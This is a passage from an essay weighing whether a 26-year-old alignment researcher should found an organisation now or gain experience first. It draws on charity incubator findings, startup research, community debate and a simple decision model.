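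These examples are evidence against the claim that only young outsiders start fields, but they don't show that established researchers are better at it. All the fields succeeded, and there is no list of failed attempts to compare them with. They were also narrower and more mathematical than alignment research. Most of their founders already had a university or company to work in, so they didn't have to start an organisation.

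### Directing other people's research

Making a discovery and running a group are often different jobs, even within one career. In the life sciences, the first author of a paper is usually the junior researcher who carried out the work, and the last author is the head of the laboratory. Li and colleagues found that laureates were first author on 45% of their prize-winning papers, compared with 31% of their other joint papers, but were no more likely than usual to be last author. This suggests that many did their prize-winning work themselves rather than directing it, though customs for ordering authors differ between fields, and scientists may take more care to claim credit for their best papers.

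Senior scientists can still make the people around them more productive. Collaborators published fewer papers after an eminent scientist died, which is some evidence of this, and earlier studies found a similar decline among co-authors. The collaborators may have lost advice, contacts or help with funding. Some may have moved to other subjects, so the 21% drop within one area probably overstates the loss. A young researcher who leaves a strong team to found her own organisation gives up some of the same help.

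Scientists have also been waiting longer to lead research. The average age at which researchers with PhDs received their first NIH grant as a project leader rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004, according to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*. According to Nintil, a personal website, the average age at a first R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent project, rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 43 in 2016.

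The burden of knowledge is unlikely to explain all of the rise in scientists' age at their first NIH grant. That age rose by more than seven years in 34 years, while Jones found that laureates' age at their highest degree rose by only about four years in a century. Much of the delay probably comes after the doctorate, when scientists work in other people's laboratories and compete for grants and permanent jobs. Some learn to direct research during that time, while others mostly wait for a chance to lead. The average age at which the NIH first funds scientists therefore doesn't show how old they need to be to lead a group well.

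The NIH Director's Early Independence Award lets a few recent doctoral graduates skip postdoctoral training and lead their own research. Its winners may achieve more than ordinary postdoctoral researchers because the NIH chose them for their promise, so their achievements can't by themselves show that early independence helps. Comparing an incubator's founders with everyone else has the same problem.

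A fairer comparison would set applicants who narrowly won against those who narrowly lost. If a panel ranks 100 people and funds ten, the tenth and eleventh are probably much alike. Many who just missed would go on to work in a senior scientist's group, so the comparison would be close to the choice facing our 26-year-old. It would have to cover many rounds of awards, since each has only a few people near the cutoff. It should also track what happened to the students and staff in each group, because a young leader could publish good papers while training people badly.

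Trainees' later careers are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A new group leader may have more time for each student, while a senior one may have more contacts and a better idea of which projects fail. But strong students can often choose a famous group, and they would probably have done well elsewhere. Comparing students who joined the same leader early and late in the leader's career would control for lasting differences between leaders, but not for the better students a leader attracts as they become better known.

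Even if studies show that early independence works well in universities, the finding might not apply to a new nonprofit. A university provides a payroll, legal advice and senior colleagues, and it carries on if one research group closes. Founders have to arrange most of this themselves.

In companies based on university research, it can be unclear who counts as a founder. A professor may supply the invention and keep her university job while a former student runs the company full time. If the professor is 55 and the student 27, their average age is 41, which describes neither of them. The average age of 44.6 for founders of firms with patents has the same problem. To learn whether seniority helps, researchers would need to record who made the discovery, who managed the staff and who worked there every day. They could then test whether companies do well with someone in their twenties in charge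 and an experienced scientist advising, an arrangement that young founders could adopt right away.

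## Founder experience in new charities

Charities are a closer comparison than companies for founders of research organisations, because charities and research organisations both live mainly on grants. The people who pay for the work are therefore rarely the people it should benefit, and a charity that helps nobody can carry on for as long as it convinces its donors. Samantha Kagel, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, says in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) that nonprofits are generally less efficient than companies because they lack market pressure.

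A charity has no owners to share a profit. Investors can back a hundred companies and do well if one becomes very large, because they own part of it. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* argues that this approach suits charities badly. Donations are limited and don't reliably go to the best charities, so a weak charity may take money that a strong one could have used.

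A charity's success is also hard to measure. A company can count its sales, while a charity has to estimate how many people it helped, how much, and what would have happened to them without it. The founders of the Maternal Health Initiative, which trained health workers in Ghana to advise new mothers on family planning, decided to close it after re-examining the evidence. They write in Asterisk's *Why We Shut Down* that such decisions are very unusual, even though the world spends more than $200 billion a year on development. A study that measured success by survival would count their charity as a failure, and would count a useless charity that stayed open as a success.

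### What the incubator's staff found

Charity Entrepreneurship began in 2018 and is now Ambitious Impact's main programme. Its staff first research what a new charity could do cheaply and well, then recruit founders, match them in pairs and train them for about two months. According to Coefficient Giving, about 85% of participants then raise enough money to run their charity for a year. By July 2026 the programme had helped launch more than 50 charities, mostly in global health or animal welfare.

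In November 2022 the incubator was short of founders for charities on tobacco taxes and fish welfare. In *CE*, a post asking people to apply, Thompson and Abel (2022) told readers not to wait for more experience. They said that age has no bearing on a founder's potential and that, according to the incubator's data, someone who runs a charity for three years will be better at it than someone who spends two years at a consultancy and then one year running a charity.

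That may well be true, but it compares three years of practice with one. To learn whether the consultancy helped, the staff would have to compare the two founders after each had run a charity for the same length of time. The comparison also provides little evidence about a founder who spends the two years at a good charity instead of at a consultancy.

Karolina Sarek of Charity Entrepreneurship wrote on 7 November that her team had found no significant correlation between a participant's age or experience and the charity's success. She said experts, meaning people with significant experience and credentials in the charity's field, did not systematically do better than newcomers with other strengths, such as an entrepreneurial character. Participants with earlier experience also said they used it much less often than what they had learned in the programme or by running their charity. Sarek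 was replying to a reader who had asked to see the data. She said her team hadn't yet put it in a form that was easy to share, but would add it to the list of things to publish. The incubator does not appear to have published it since.

Sarek explains this by saying that many of these charities do work nobody could have prepared for. For example, no university offers a degree in shrimp welfare on Vietnamese farms. This is a good reason to doubt the value of expertise in the field, but a weaker one to doubt the value of experience in managing staff or raising money, which a shrimp charity needs as much as any other.

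### How much 23 charities can show

The incubator Charity Entrepreneurship had launched 23 charities by 2022, according to EA Funds' *What problem is Charity Entrepreneurship working on?* With so few charities, a correlation between founder experience and success would have to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, about what Unger and colleagues found between business owners' knowledge and skills and their success, a study of 23 charities would miss it about six times in seven. Counting founders separately wouldn't help much, because co-founders share their charity's result.

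The finding makes a very strong effect of age or experience unlikely, at least among the people the programme admitted, but it is consistent with either a modest effect or none. Some of the 23 were also too new to judge.

Sarek didn't say how her team measured success. Four months later, *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (Zarosa, 2023) gave the incubator's estimate of how the same number of charities were doing. About 40% were at least as cost-effective as the strongest charities in their fields, 40% were having some effect but were not yet that cost-effective or were harder to judge, and 20% had closed or might close. Every new charity spends its first year in the middle group, whatever its founders are like. If Sarek's team used ratings this coarse, they would have found it even harder to detect a difference between founders.

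Several readers thought these results were too good. One asked whether the measurement was circular, since the incubator chooses ideas based on its own research and may then use the same research to judge the charities. Joey Savoie, who co-founded the incubator, agreed this was a real concern and said the best answer was evaluation by outsiders such as GiveWell, which researches charities for donors. Circular ratings would also hide the value of founder experience, because a rating based mostly on research done before a charity existed would depend little on who founded it.

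But the incubator's *Tips* page also reports that, in its data, founders are consistently the strongest predictor of how well a charity will do. The top 20% of founders produce most of the impact, and the staff's assessments of applicants predicted fairly accurately who those founders would be. The page explains that a founder makes hundreds of choices, and that a few bad ones can ruin a charity.

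Founders can matter this much even if their age and experience don't, if their character or judgement matters instead. Kagel looks for grit and a dogged focus on impact more than for credentials. The staff's predictions may succeed partly because founders they rate highly get more help and warmer introductions to donors, though. In a later post listing the traits it wants, Charity Entrepreneurship says that credentials, age and specialised experience are not what makes a good founder. When a reader asked whether anyone had tested the list, a staff member replied that it came from interviews and case studies, and that charities were hard to compare because their work and surroundings differ so much. That difficulty applies equally to the finding about age.

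### What a strict filter does to the result

Thompson and Abel say that about 3,000 people applied each year, of whom about 300 were relevant candidates and perhaps 20 got in. The finding about age and experience covers only the people who got in, and this kind of selection can make experience look less useful than it is.

Suppose an incubator has nine applicants, each scored 1, 2 or 3 for ability and 1, 2 or 3 for experience, and each of the nine possible combinations occurs once. A founder's result is the sum of the two scores, so a point of experience is worth as much as a point of ability. The incubator can see both scores and admits everyone whose sum is at least 4.

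| Experience | Average result, all applicants | Average ability, those admitted | Average result, those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Each point of experience adds a full point to the average result among all applicants, but only half a point among those admitted. The least experienced applicants needed the highest ability to get in, while the most experienced got in whatever their ability. Experience is just as useful to those admitted, but the more experienced among them have lower ability on average, which cancels half of the benefit.

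The benefit can disappear if the incubator overrates experience. Suppose it counts experience twice and admits people whose new total is at least 7. It then takes the three most experienced applicants, whose results average 5, and one applicant with middling experience and high ability, whose result is also 5. Among these four founders, experience would appear to make no difference.

If the incubator ignored experience and admitted only on ability, there would be no distortion. Charity Entrepreneurship says it doesn't select for experience, and if that is true, its finding may be less misleading than the example suggests. But its admissions process probably rewards some kinds of experience unintentionally. The first item on its list of desirable traits is having started or led earlier projects, and the application includes exercises, such as building a scoring table to compare several options,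 that people may do better after a few years of work.

Robert Wiblin raised a related objection in a comment on the 2022 post. He said that people who start a charity early are probably more confident, perhaps because they are more capable. Sarek agreed this was plausible, but said her team had found no significant correlation between confidence and success either. This result has the same weakness as the original finding, since it comes from the same few charities and the same admissions process.

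The finding is still useful to a programme that selects as strictly as the incubator does. The incubator's record suggests that an inexperienced applicant who passes the tests won't do much worse than the others who pass. But it would be a mistake to stop giving credit for experience. In the example, the six people admitted on the sum of both scores have an average result of 4.67, while the six with the most ability would average 4.5. The finding is even less useful to a funder who encourages young researchers without testing them, because those researchers are more like the whole pool of applicants.

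### Charities without an incubator

Two academic studies looked at founders who had been selected less strictly. *Factors contributing to the early failure of small new charity start-ups* (Bennett, 2016) surveyed the former heads of 182 small British charities that had closed within two years of registering, and the heads of 356 that had lasted at least that long. Charities whose heads had worked in charities before were significantly more likely to survive.

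This is some evidence that relevant experience helps, and it includes the failed charities that most lists leave out. But fewer than half of the people Bennett approached took part, and those who were embarrassed about closing a charity may have been the least willing to answer. Experienced heads may also have been better at persuading donors without being better at helping anyone. Bennett recommends that would-be founders do a short work placement in a charity or shadow someone who runs one. A 26-year-old could do that in a few months, although Bennett didn't test whether that would be enough.

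Andersson (2020), in *How Valuable is Experience?*, studied people at an earlier stage, after they had attended a free workshop in Kansas City on how to set up a nonprofit. In 2016 he surveyed the 304 people who had attended since January 2013 and had a working email address. He received 137 usable answers and left out 19 people who were still trying to start a nonprofit. Of the remaining 118, 40 had a nonprofit running and 78 had given up. Their average age was 36.

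Andersson estimated how each trait changed the odds of launching, holding the others constant. The ranges below, calculated from his standard errors, show how uncertain the estimates are.

| Trait | Odds of launching multiplied by | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Had started an organisation before | 3.4 | 1.1 to 10 |
| Had managed in a nonprofit | 2.1 | 0.7 to 6.7 |
| Had a college degree | 1.4 | 0.5 to 3.9 |
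| Each additional founder | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

Having started a company or nonprofit before was the only kind of experience with a statistically significant effect. Andersson describes these founders as more than three times as likely to succeed, but his figure is an odds ratio, so the difference in probability is smaller. For example, someone with a one-in-three chance of launching has odds of 1 to 2. Multiplying those odds by 3.4 gives 1.7 to 1, or a 63% chance, slightly less than double.

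Only 21 people in the study had started anything before, which is why the range is so wide. They may have been unusually persistent people who would have launched their nonprofits without that experience. Still, the result is consistent with the better track records of serial founders in business.

Andersson found no significant effect of management experience, but only 32 people had any, and his best estimate is that it doubles the odds. His study therefore doesn't contradict Bennett's. He also asked only whether people had such experience, so six months of managing a nonprofit counted the same as twenty years.

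Age had no significant effect either. The estimate was that each extra year lowered the odds of launching by about 4%, which would make a 36-year-old's odds about a third lower than those of a 26-year-old who gave the same answers about education and experience. Older people may have more to lose by leaving a job, or may see sooner that an idea won't work. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it recorded only whether people launched, not whether their nonprofits did any good, so some of the 78 who gave up may have made the right decision.

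Larger founding teams also did better, but this may be partly because teams grow as they get closer to opening. A nonprofit that is about to open usually needs a board, so people who get that far recruit others and may then count them as founders.

Andersson's result also fits Charity Entrepreneurship's practice better than the incubator's slogans do. The incubator plays down age and credentials, but it looks for people who have started things, even small ones that a 26-year-old can easily have started, such as a student group, a conference or a newsletter. Ben Williamson, its recruitment director, said in *AMA with AIM's Director of Recruitment and MHI co-founder* (2024) that applicants tend to think they need more experience than they do, and that several excellent participants had been in their very early twenties.

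Training may also explain why experience seems to matter less inside the incubator than in Bennett's survey. The programme gives its founders a researched idea, a partner, a budget to work from and people to call when something goes wrong. Most founders of small British charities had to find these themselves, and earlier work in a charity is one way to do so.

### Charities that need a specialist

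In 2026 the incubator made an exception to its usual approach. *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track*, published in April, invited mid-career professionals to apply to found two charities. One would persuade governments to spend foreign aid more effectively, and the other would get food companies to use less salt. The incubator had offered the salt idea to its usual participants five times in a row without finding the right founders.

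The programme had tried the aid idea before, with the Center for Effective Aid Policy. The charity left the programme in October 2022 with $160,000, a few weeks before Sarek described her team's findings, and closed in May 2024. Neither founder had worked in development. According to the director's account of the closure, they spent months learning the field's acronyms, and their briefings were never good enough to win over the senior people they eventually met. He thinks a pair with at least one senior development professional would have significantly better odds.

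He also gives reasons that have little to do with experience. Hundreds of other organisations were competing for the same budgets, few politicians cared enough to act, his own morale sank, and his co-founder left after having a child. He doesn't claim to know which of these mattered most. One failure is weak evidence, but his account suggests that inexperience does the most harm when a charity's work spans many subjects. He says a newcomer can become an expert on a single subject such as tobacco control or road safety, but advising a ministry on its whole aid budget requires a good understanding of everything from schools to democracy.

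The specialist track is therefore meant for people who already know the officials and how they make decisions. Staff expect to pair each specialist with one of the programme's usual generalists, so a young founder could still help run one of these charities alongside someone the ministry already trusts.

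## How alignment research organisations differ from startups

The founder of an alignment research organisation first has to decide which research would be useful, whereas a charity founder usually knows what she has to deliver, such as less salt in food. The research founder may not find out for years whether she chose well. People in the field disagree about how much experience this choice takes, and in arguing about it they raise most of the ways these organisations differ from the startups economists have studied.

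### Reasons to encourage more founders

Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that talent was going unused. Apollo Research was hiring, and he thought the applicants it couldn't take were good enough to staff a handful of other organisations. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure covers people who could do something useful within a month, and the higher one includes people who would need up to six months and good supervision. He had no solid method for either estimate, and he warned readers that he was biased because he had just founded an organisation.

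If a new organisation's staff would otherwise do no alignment research, the field loses little even if the organisation fails, and the staff can take what they have learned to another team. Hobbhahn therefore wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year, and was happy for the money to go to fairly junior researchers. He argued that people can learn to lead research, in reply to the objection that such groups lack leaders. He knew many people who had never led research but who he thought could run a programme for three to ten people.

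This argument applies better to a new organisation's staff than to its founder. Someone who can choose a research direction, raise money and manage four colleagues is probably one of the few people existing teams most want to hire, so one of those teams loses her if she starts her own organisation. The argument also depends on the job market of 2023. A later article, *Building the field of AI safety*, says the field needs more skilled people. Both claims could be true if many people can carry out a project and few can plan one, but then a new organisation helps only if its founder can plan projects.

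Kidd argues that founders multiply what other people can do. He is a former quantum physicist who co-directs MATS, which has grown from 15 participants to 175, according to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in November 2025, he says that mentor applications to MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year and participant applications 1.8-fold, but the number of people who end up doing research is growing only 1.25-fold. He thinks too few people found organisations because the field gives researchers more status, and often more pay, than founders. As a founder, he has an interest in this argument, and he admits he has less evidence for his claims than he would like.

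Kidd would like the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. At 25% a year, it would grow sixfold. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, which existing organisations might manage by hiring faster, while growing a hundredfold would take 78%. Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure replied that anyone who simply wants a bigger field can join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind and help it recruit, though he thinks many of those employers do harm. Kidd doesn't believe a great founder would achieve more by joining one.

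### Reasons to get experience first

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (which studies models' internal calculations), generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation. He argues that founders constantly have to judge what is best and, unlike junior employees, have no mentor to defer to. The questions are very hard, and founders often get no clear sign that they have judged badly, so there is a good chance they end up with a mediocre organisation.

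He thinks this holds even for founders who take up an existing line of research, and he considers most attempts to found interpretability organisations doomed. Training and recruitment programmes seem a little less risky to him. He wants more good founders, but doubts that loudly encouraging junior people to found organisations will produce them.

Kidd replied that founding, like research, is best learned by doing. He pointed out that Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and has since become one of the field's most valuable mentors. This is a fair example of learning on the job, but Nanda learned inside a programme that other people ran. If he had been a poor mentor, MATS could have stopped sending him researchers. A founder who turns out to be a poor judge of research directions may be harder to replace, because she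 may already have a lease, a payroll and several employees who moved city to join her.

When other readers pressed him, Kidd said that junior people weren't his main audience and that strong researchers should found research organisations. But he thinks people starting advocacy, product or training organisations might learn on the job, and that the experience they need "might be surprisingly low". He and Nanda therefore disagree less about who should found a research organisation than about who will respond to public encouragement. Neither names an age. Both would want to know whether our 26-year-old is already a strong researcher, and Nanda would also ask who her co-founder is.

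Habryka also wants many more people to found organisations, but he worries about encouraging the young to do so. He guesses that most would end up making reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and selling them to AI companies. A founder can describe these tasks as safety work because they train a model to make fewer mistakes, but Habryka thinks most of them just make models more capable. He isn't confident that this makes the world much worse, but he is fairly sure it doesn't make it much better.

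Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two. Kidd's numbers cover founders of every age and don't show what young people do after someone encourages them, so they can't be used to test the warning. Another reader defended the practice tasks, arguing that a model trained to lie less would be easier to monitor and more useful for safety research.

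### Research without customers

Alignment research, like charity, has no sales to measure its success by, and its value depends partly on how well it will work on AI systems that don't exist yet. According to another reply to Kidd, funders, AI companies, and the opinion of people in the San Francisco Bay Area take the place of customers for a nonprofit in this field.

These groups overlap. Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, started a grant programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The programme's funding had grown to £27 million by the time the institute announced the first 60 grants, and its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how AI companies also do a growing share of safety research. A company like Anthropic can therefore help pay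 for outside research, use the results, and hire the researchers. A company's interest is some evidence that the work is useful, but it may be least interested in work that would slow the company down.

The lack of customers weakens Graham's argument that cheap living gives young founders time to find a better plan. Extra time helps a software founder because she can see when nobody is using her product. An alignment researcher can live just as cheaply and spend the extra two years on the same bad plan, because funders like it and her papers are cited. Good judgement at the start matters more if she can't learn quickly from her mistakes.

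But a lack of feedback also limits what older researchers have learned. Someone who has spent ten years choosing research directions, and has rarely found out which choices were right, may have gained more confidence than skill. Skill is also hard to judge. Kidd and Habryka both know the MATS programme well, but they value different things in a researcher and disagree about whether its participants are getting better or worse. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd says participants' technical ability has risen steadily, based on mentors' ratings, later jobs and a coding test. Habryka says the typical participant has obviously got worse, since many can no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk.

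Experience probably teaches most reliably where feedback is quick. Researchers soon learn whether their code works, managers soon learn whether people leave, and applicants learn within months whether a funder said yes. Founding an organisation uses these coding, management and fundraising skills, but they don't include knowing which research is worth doing.

A founder who relies on funders' reactions may also end up doing work that others already do. One reader told Kidd that the best reason to found an organisation is that everyone else is neglecting a problem, and that asking incubators and investors for advice tends to lead to yet another company that tests AI models. Kidd disagreed. He counted only three or four sizeable testing organisations and would be glad if their number doubled. But if the reader is right, founders with familiar ideas would score highest in a study that measured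 success by money raised. That would probably favour people with conventional careers, whether or not their research was better.

### When a failure does harm

An investor can lose only what she put in, so she can back many strange ideas in the hope that one succeeds. A reader called Cleo told Kidd that this reasoning fails in AI safety because an organisation there can do as much harm as good, and that founders in the field should avoid risk.

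Suppose a funder makes ten $1 million grants. One leads to research worth $20 million to the world, eight achieve nothing, and one does $15 million of damage, perhaps by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. Together the grants are worth $5 million, half of what they cost. An investor who put $1 million into each of ten companies and earned $20 million from one would double her money, even if another company did the same damage, because she would lose only her $1 million stake in it.

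Kidd thinks a small alignment organisation is unlikely to do serious harm unless it becomes a major AI developer or discredits the cause through bad advocacy. So many people are already working to make AI more capable that a small organisation can add little to their progress. Hobbhahn similarly estimated in 2023 that an organisation with less than about $50 million couldn't train a model close to the most advanced ones.

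An organisation can also cause harm through the people it influences. One reader helped recruit researchers at workshops between 2018 and 2020. His clearest success was persuading a participant to take up AI safety, but a few months later that participant left an unrelated job to make OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimates that only about 2% of former MATS participants work on making models more capable at leading AI companies. That low figure is reassuring if safety work at those companies is useful, which some of his critics doubt.

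It is less clear that inexperienced founders do more of the harm. They may be worse at foreseeing it, but they also raise less money and persuade fewer people. Habryka suggested that the central examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. If he is right that many such companies do harm, very capable founders have done far more of it than any struggling organisation run by 26-year-olds. Studies of startups don't provide evidence on this, because they count a harmful company as a success if it grows.

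Cleo also warns about what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten people could each start the same risky project, and nine of them think it would do harm, the tenth may start it anyway, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic opinion rather than the average one. A young founder who knows few people in the field is less likely to hear from the other nine, but she can correct that in a few weeks by showing her plan to people who might object.

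### Which experience is relevant

In studies of startups, experience helped most when it matched the new company's work. In alignment research it isn't obvious what counts as a match, because a founder's work draws on several kinds of experience and one person rarely has them all.

Experience in alignment research is the closest equivalent to the industry experience that predicted success among American founders. Few people have much of it. Hobbhahn estimated that between 100 and 500 people worked on alignment full time in 2023. If the field has grown by 25% a year and nobody has left, about half of today's researchers have at least three years' experience (1 ÷ 1.25³) and about a tenth have at least ten years' (1 ÷ 1.25¹⁰). If it has instead doubled every year, only an eighth have at least three years' experience. A 26-year-old who started at 22 could therefore be among the more experienced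 half of her field, which would be almost impossible in medical devices.

A researcher with four years in alignment hasn't necessarily learned as much as someone with four years in medical devices. An engineer in an old industry works with people who have seen dozens of products succeed or fail, while a young alignment researcher's supervisor may have started only a few years before her. The American result on industry experience comes from industries where people had well-tested knowledge to pass on, so it may overstate the value of the same number of years in alignment.

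Many more people have experience in machine learning than in alignment. Machine learning experience resembles experience in a company's broad industry, and American founders with that kind of experience did almost as well as those with the closest match. If alignment is similar, an engineer from an AI company could be a good founder after a short time in the field. Habryka would object that the field doesn't lack machine learning skill. Kidd says that most MATS mentors, who supervise the research, mainly want people to carry out experiments.

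*Retrospective* is a programmer's account of a startup that failed despite his software experience. In early 2021 he began preparing to leave a comfortable job, and he then tried to build a startup that would help with alignment. He hadn't felt competent to do technical alignment research himself. He blames the failure on the rapid progress of language models and the usual difficulties of startups. An alignment researcher might have expected that progress, but many didn't.

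Many people outside the field know how to manage staff. Their experience resembles the task-related experience that Unger and colleagues found more useful to business owners than general schooling, and the charity work that Bennett linked to survival. Hobbhahn thinks excellent management is hard but learnable, partly from books. One of Kidd's readers was less sure that the field has learned it. The field reminded him of organisations that say they can hire only people who share their beliefs, but may actually be unable to manage anyone else.

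Few people have much practice at raising money for alignment research, because only a few funders specialise in it. The closest startup research is by Gompers and colleagues, who present evidence that a founder's reputation helps their next company. But a newcomer can sometimes meet the right people quickly. Kidd thinks that without a workshop Lightcone ran in the winter of 2021–22, he would have struggled to make the connections he needed to expand MATS.

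Habryka cares most about whether a founder understands the whole problem, which years of work don't guarantee. He wants would-be founders to show this understanding by publishing their ideas, or to spend substantial time with a mentor who has done so. Another reader asked how anyone can recognise good strategic thinking, since the standard seemed fuzzy to him. It is, but a funder can at least read an applicant's writing and ask her to defend it, much as Unger and colleagues advise.

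### Apollo and the experienced co-founder

Nanda also said he struggles to think of an organisation that has gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder. Another reader asked about Apollo Research. Hobbhahn was 27 and leading Apollo when the British magazine Prospect interviewed him in late 2023, shortly before he was due to speak at the British government's AI safety summit.

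One person replied that Chris Akin, Apollo's chief operating officer, was highly experienced and had joined shortly after it began. Someone else objected that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety, and that Akin's LinkedIn profile showed none. Both could be right. If experience in running an organisation counts, Apollo had it very early, though from an executive and not a co-founder. If only alignment research counts, the answer depends on how much of it Hobbhahn and his co-founders had done, which can't be determined from the replies or from Hobbhahn's age.

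The meaning of "gone well" is also unclear for an organisation. In his post, Kidd listed Apollo among "less-influential research orgs" that deserve more attention, but in a reply he named it as one of the central examples of success. If people judge success this loosely, they may judge experience loosely too, and remember a founder as highly experienced and competent because her organisation did well.

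A count of founders' ages and backgrounds across the field would help, but nobody cited one in reply to Kidd, and none seems to have been published. A few well-known cases can't replace it. Kidd's list of central successes has 16 names. Suppose that 12 of the 16 had an experienced co-founder, which would seem to support Nanda, and that Kidd's figure of 150 organisations covers the whole field. The meaning of the 12 depends on the organisations nobody talks about:

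| Organisations with an experienced co-founder, out of 150 | Success rate with one | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 11% (12 of 112) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| 45 | 27% (12 of 45) | 4% (4 of 105) |

The same 16 successes could have occurred whether an experienced co-founder makes no difference or makes success seven times as likely. If Apollo really had no experienced co-founder, it disproves the claim that every successful organisation had one, but a single exception is almost no evidence of how such a co-founder affects the odds of success.

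MATS could start collecting data on founders from its former participants, about 10% of whom have founded something, according to Kidd. It presumably knows what they had done before they applied, and could ask how old they were and what became of their organisations, including those that closed. Judges who didn't know who the founders were could then rate the research. As with the charity incubator, though, strict admissions could hide some of the value of experience.

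### Pairing young founders with experienced people

Nanda has no objection to founders who know little about AI safety if they have a co-founder who knows a lot. Kidd also recommends pairs, usually one person with strong technical skills and one who is good at running an organisation. The suggestions differ because the second person in Kidd's pair may not be able to judge research. A 26-year-old researcher who teams up with a 40-year-old office manager gets help with budgets and hiring, but has nobody to tell her if her research direction is poor.

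Startup data give some support to pairing new founders with experienced ones. In Gompers and colleagues' study, companies did much better if at least one founder had succeeded before, though such founders can choose the most promising partners. This selection problem may be worse in alignment. Hobbhahn observed that the people best able to lead research mostly work at large AI companies, where they have high pay, plenty of computing power and good colleagues, and that they rarely leave to start something. The experienced researchers willing to join a beginner may therefore be those with fewer offers.

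An adviser is easier to find than a co-founder because she can keep her current job. She may need only a few conversations to warn a founder off a bad research plan or a harmful project, but she isn't there to make the many smaller judgements that Nanda worries about.

Constellation's incubator for AI safety organisations doesn't require earlier experience of founding. It wants founders who have already tested their plan, and Constellation says that at this stage candid feedback from people who understand the work is scarcer than money. Help is also becoming easier to find without joining a programme. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* announced a public list for founders in April 2026, largely at Kidd's suggestion.

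The incubators have published little about results. Seldon Labs, which supports companies working on AI security and related products, reports that the teams in its first group raised more than $10 million in total. Catalyze Impact reports that participants in its pilot, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, estimated that it had brought their work forward by about 11 months on average. At the end of the in-person part, 85% said it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time.

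These are the opinions of people who had just finished the programme, and it is hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help. Catalyze names three of the pilot's eleven organisations as promising: Luthien, which had raised nearly $190,000; Coordinal Research, with $110,000; and Wiser Human, with $15,000. These sums are firmer evidence than the participants' opinions, but they show only that funders were interested. Catalyze doesn't compare the organisations with ones started by similar founders without an incubator, or report results by founder age.

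The founders it describes were also experienced. Luthien's founder had been a machine learning engineer at Meta and Amazon, and one of Wiser Human's founders had managed digital risks for many years. Their early success is consistent with the view that experience in a related field is enough, but it provides little evidence about how a 26-year-old who has only done research would do.

By May 2026, Ronak Mehta was winding down Coordinal, which he had co-founded, despite his experience and the support he had received. Coordinal was building a system to run safety experiments automatically from a researcher's written request. Mehta had been a postdoctoral researcher, trained at MATS and worked for a year as a research engineer at a startup, according to his application on Manifund, a website for funding such projects. He told Catalyze that he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze.

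Mehta gives several reasons. AI companies released tools that did much of what he was building. He was founder, researcher and engineer at once, spent months on grant applications, and showed his work to too few people. He also parted from two co-founders within about four months, which he believes was right both times. He thinks founders are advised to find a co-founder partly to reassure funders. His experience suggests caution about matching people quickly, though an experienced researcher who knew him well might still have helped.

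In a last attempt to raise money, he asked Coefficient Giving for about $1 million to hire a team. It turned him down in April 2026, saying he didn't have enough research experience. Most 26-year-olds have less, so one who gets into an incubator that doesn't require experience could still fail to raise money from the field's largest funder.

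## Founding now or after several years in a team

Suppose a 26-year-old alignment researcher can raise the money to start an organisation this year, but could instead join a good research team for three years and start one at 29. To compare the two plans, she needs to estimate everything in this table. Values are in years of her own work in a good team, and the example figures are guesses.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
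|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Chance that an organisation started now succeeds | 10% |
| pₜ | Chance that one started after t years succeeds | 15% |
| V₀ | Value of a successful organisation started now | 60 |
| Vₜ | Value of a successful organisation started after t years | 44 |
| W | Work she does in a team during those t years | 3 |
| q | Chance that she founds anything after waiting | 70% |
| r | Chance that she tries again after a failure | 30% |
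| S | Average value of that second attempt | 0.5 |
| C | Cost of a failure to other people | 1 |

Founding now does more good if:

p₀V₀ − (1 − p₀)C + (1 − p₀)rS > W + q[pₜVₜ − (1 − pₜ)C − W]

The left side adds up the value of a success, what other people lose if she fails, and what she might still achieve by trying again. The loss to others includes the work her staff could have done elsewhere, the grant money another group could have used, and any damage the organisation does. The right side adds the value of her work in the team to what she would gain by founding something later. She would then give up three years of team work at 29 instead of at 26, so W is subtracted again inside the brackets.

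For simplicity, we assume that a failed organisation lasts t years and that its founder then returns to a team. The value of a successful organisation excludes the team work its founder would have done after the first t years. We give the second attempt the same 10% chance of success as the first, because founders who have failed seem to do about as well as first-time founders.

With the example figures, founding now comes to 5.2 and waiting to 4.9. The guesses are much too rough for that gap to mean anything, and small changes to them reverse it. Waiting comes out ahead if three years in the team raise her chance of success to 17% instead of 15%, or if she is certain to found something later.

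### The odds and the loss from delay

Studies of startups are most useful for estimating how much her chance of success would rise. Azoulay and colleagues found that 0.11% of founders new to their broad industry reached the top 0.1% of companies, compared with 0.26% of those with at least three years in the same narrow industry. Suppose that three years in a team would move our researcher from the lower rate to the higher one, that she is certain to found something later, and that failures cost other people nothing and nobody tries again. Waiting then wins if:

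Vₜ ÷ V₀ > 0.11 ÷ 0.26 = 0.42

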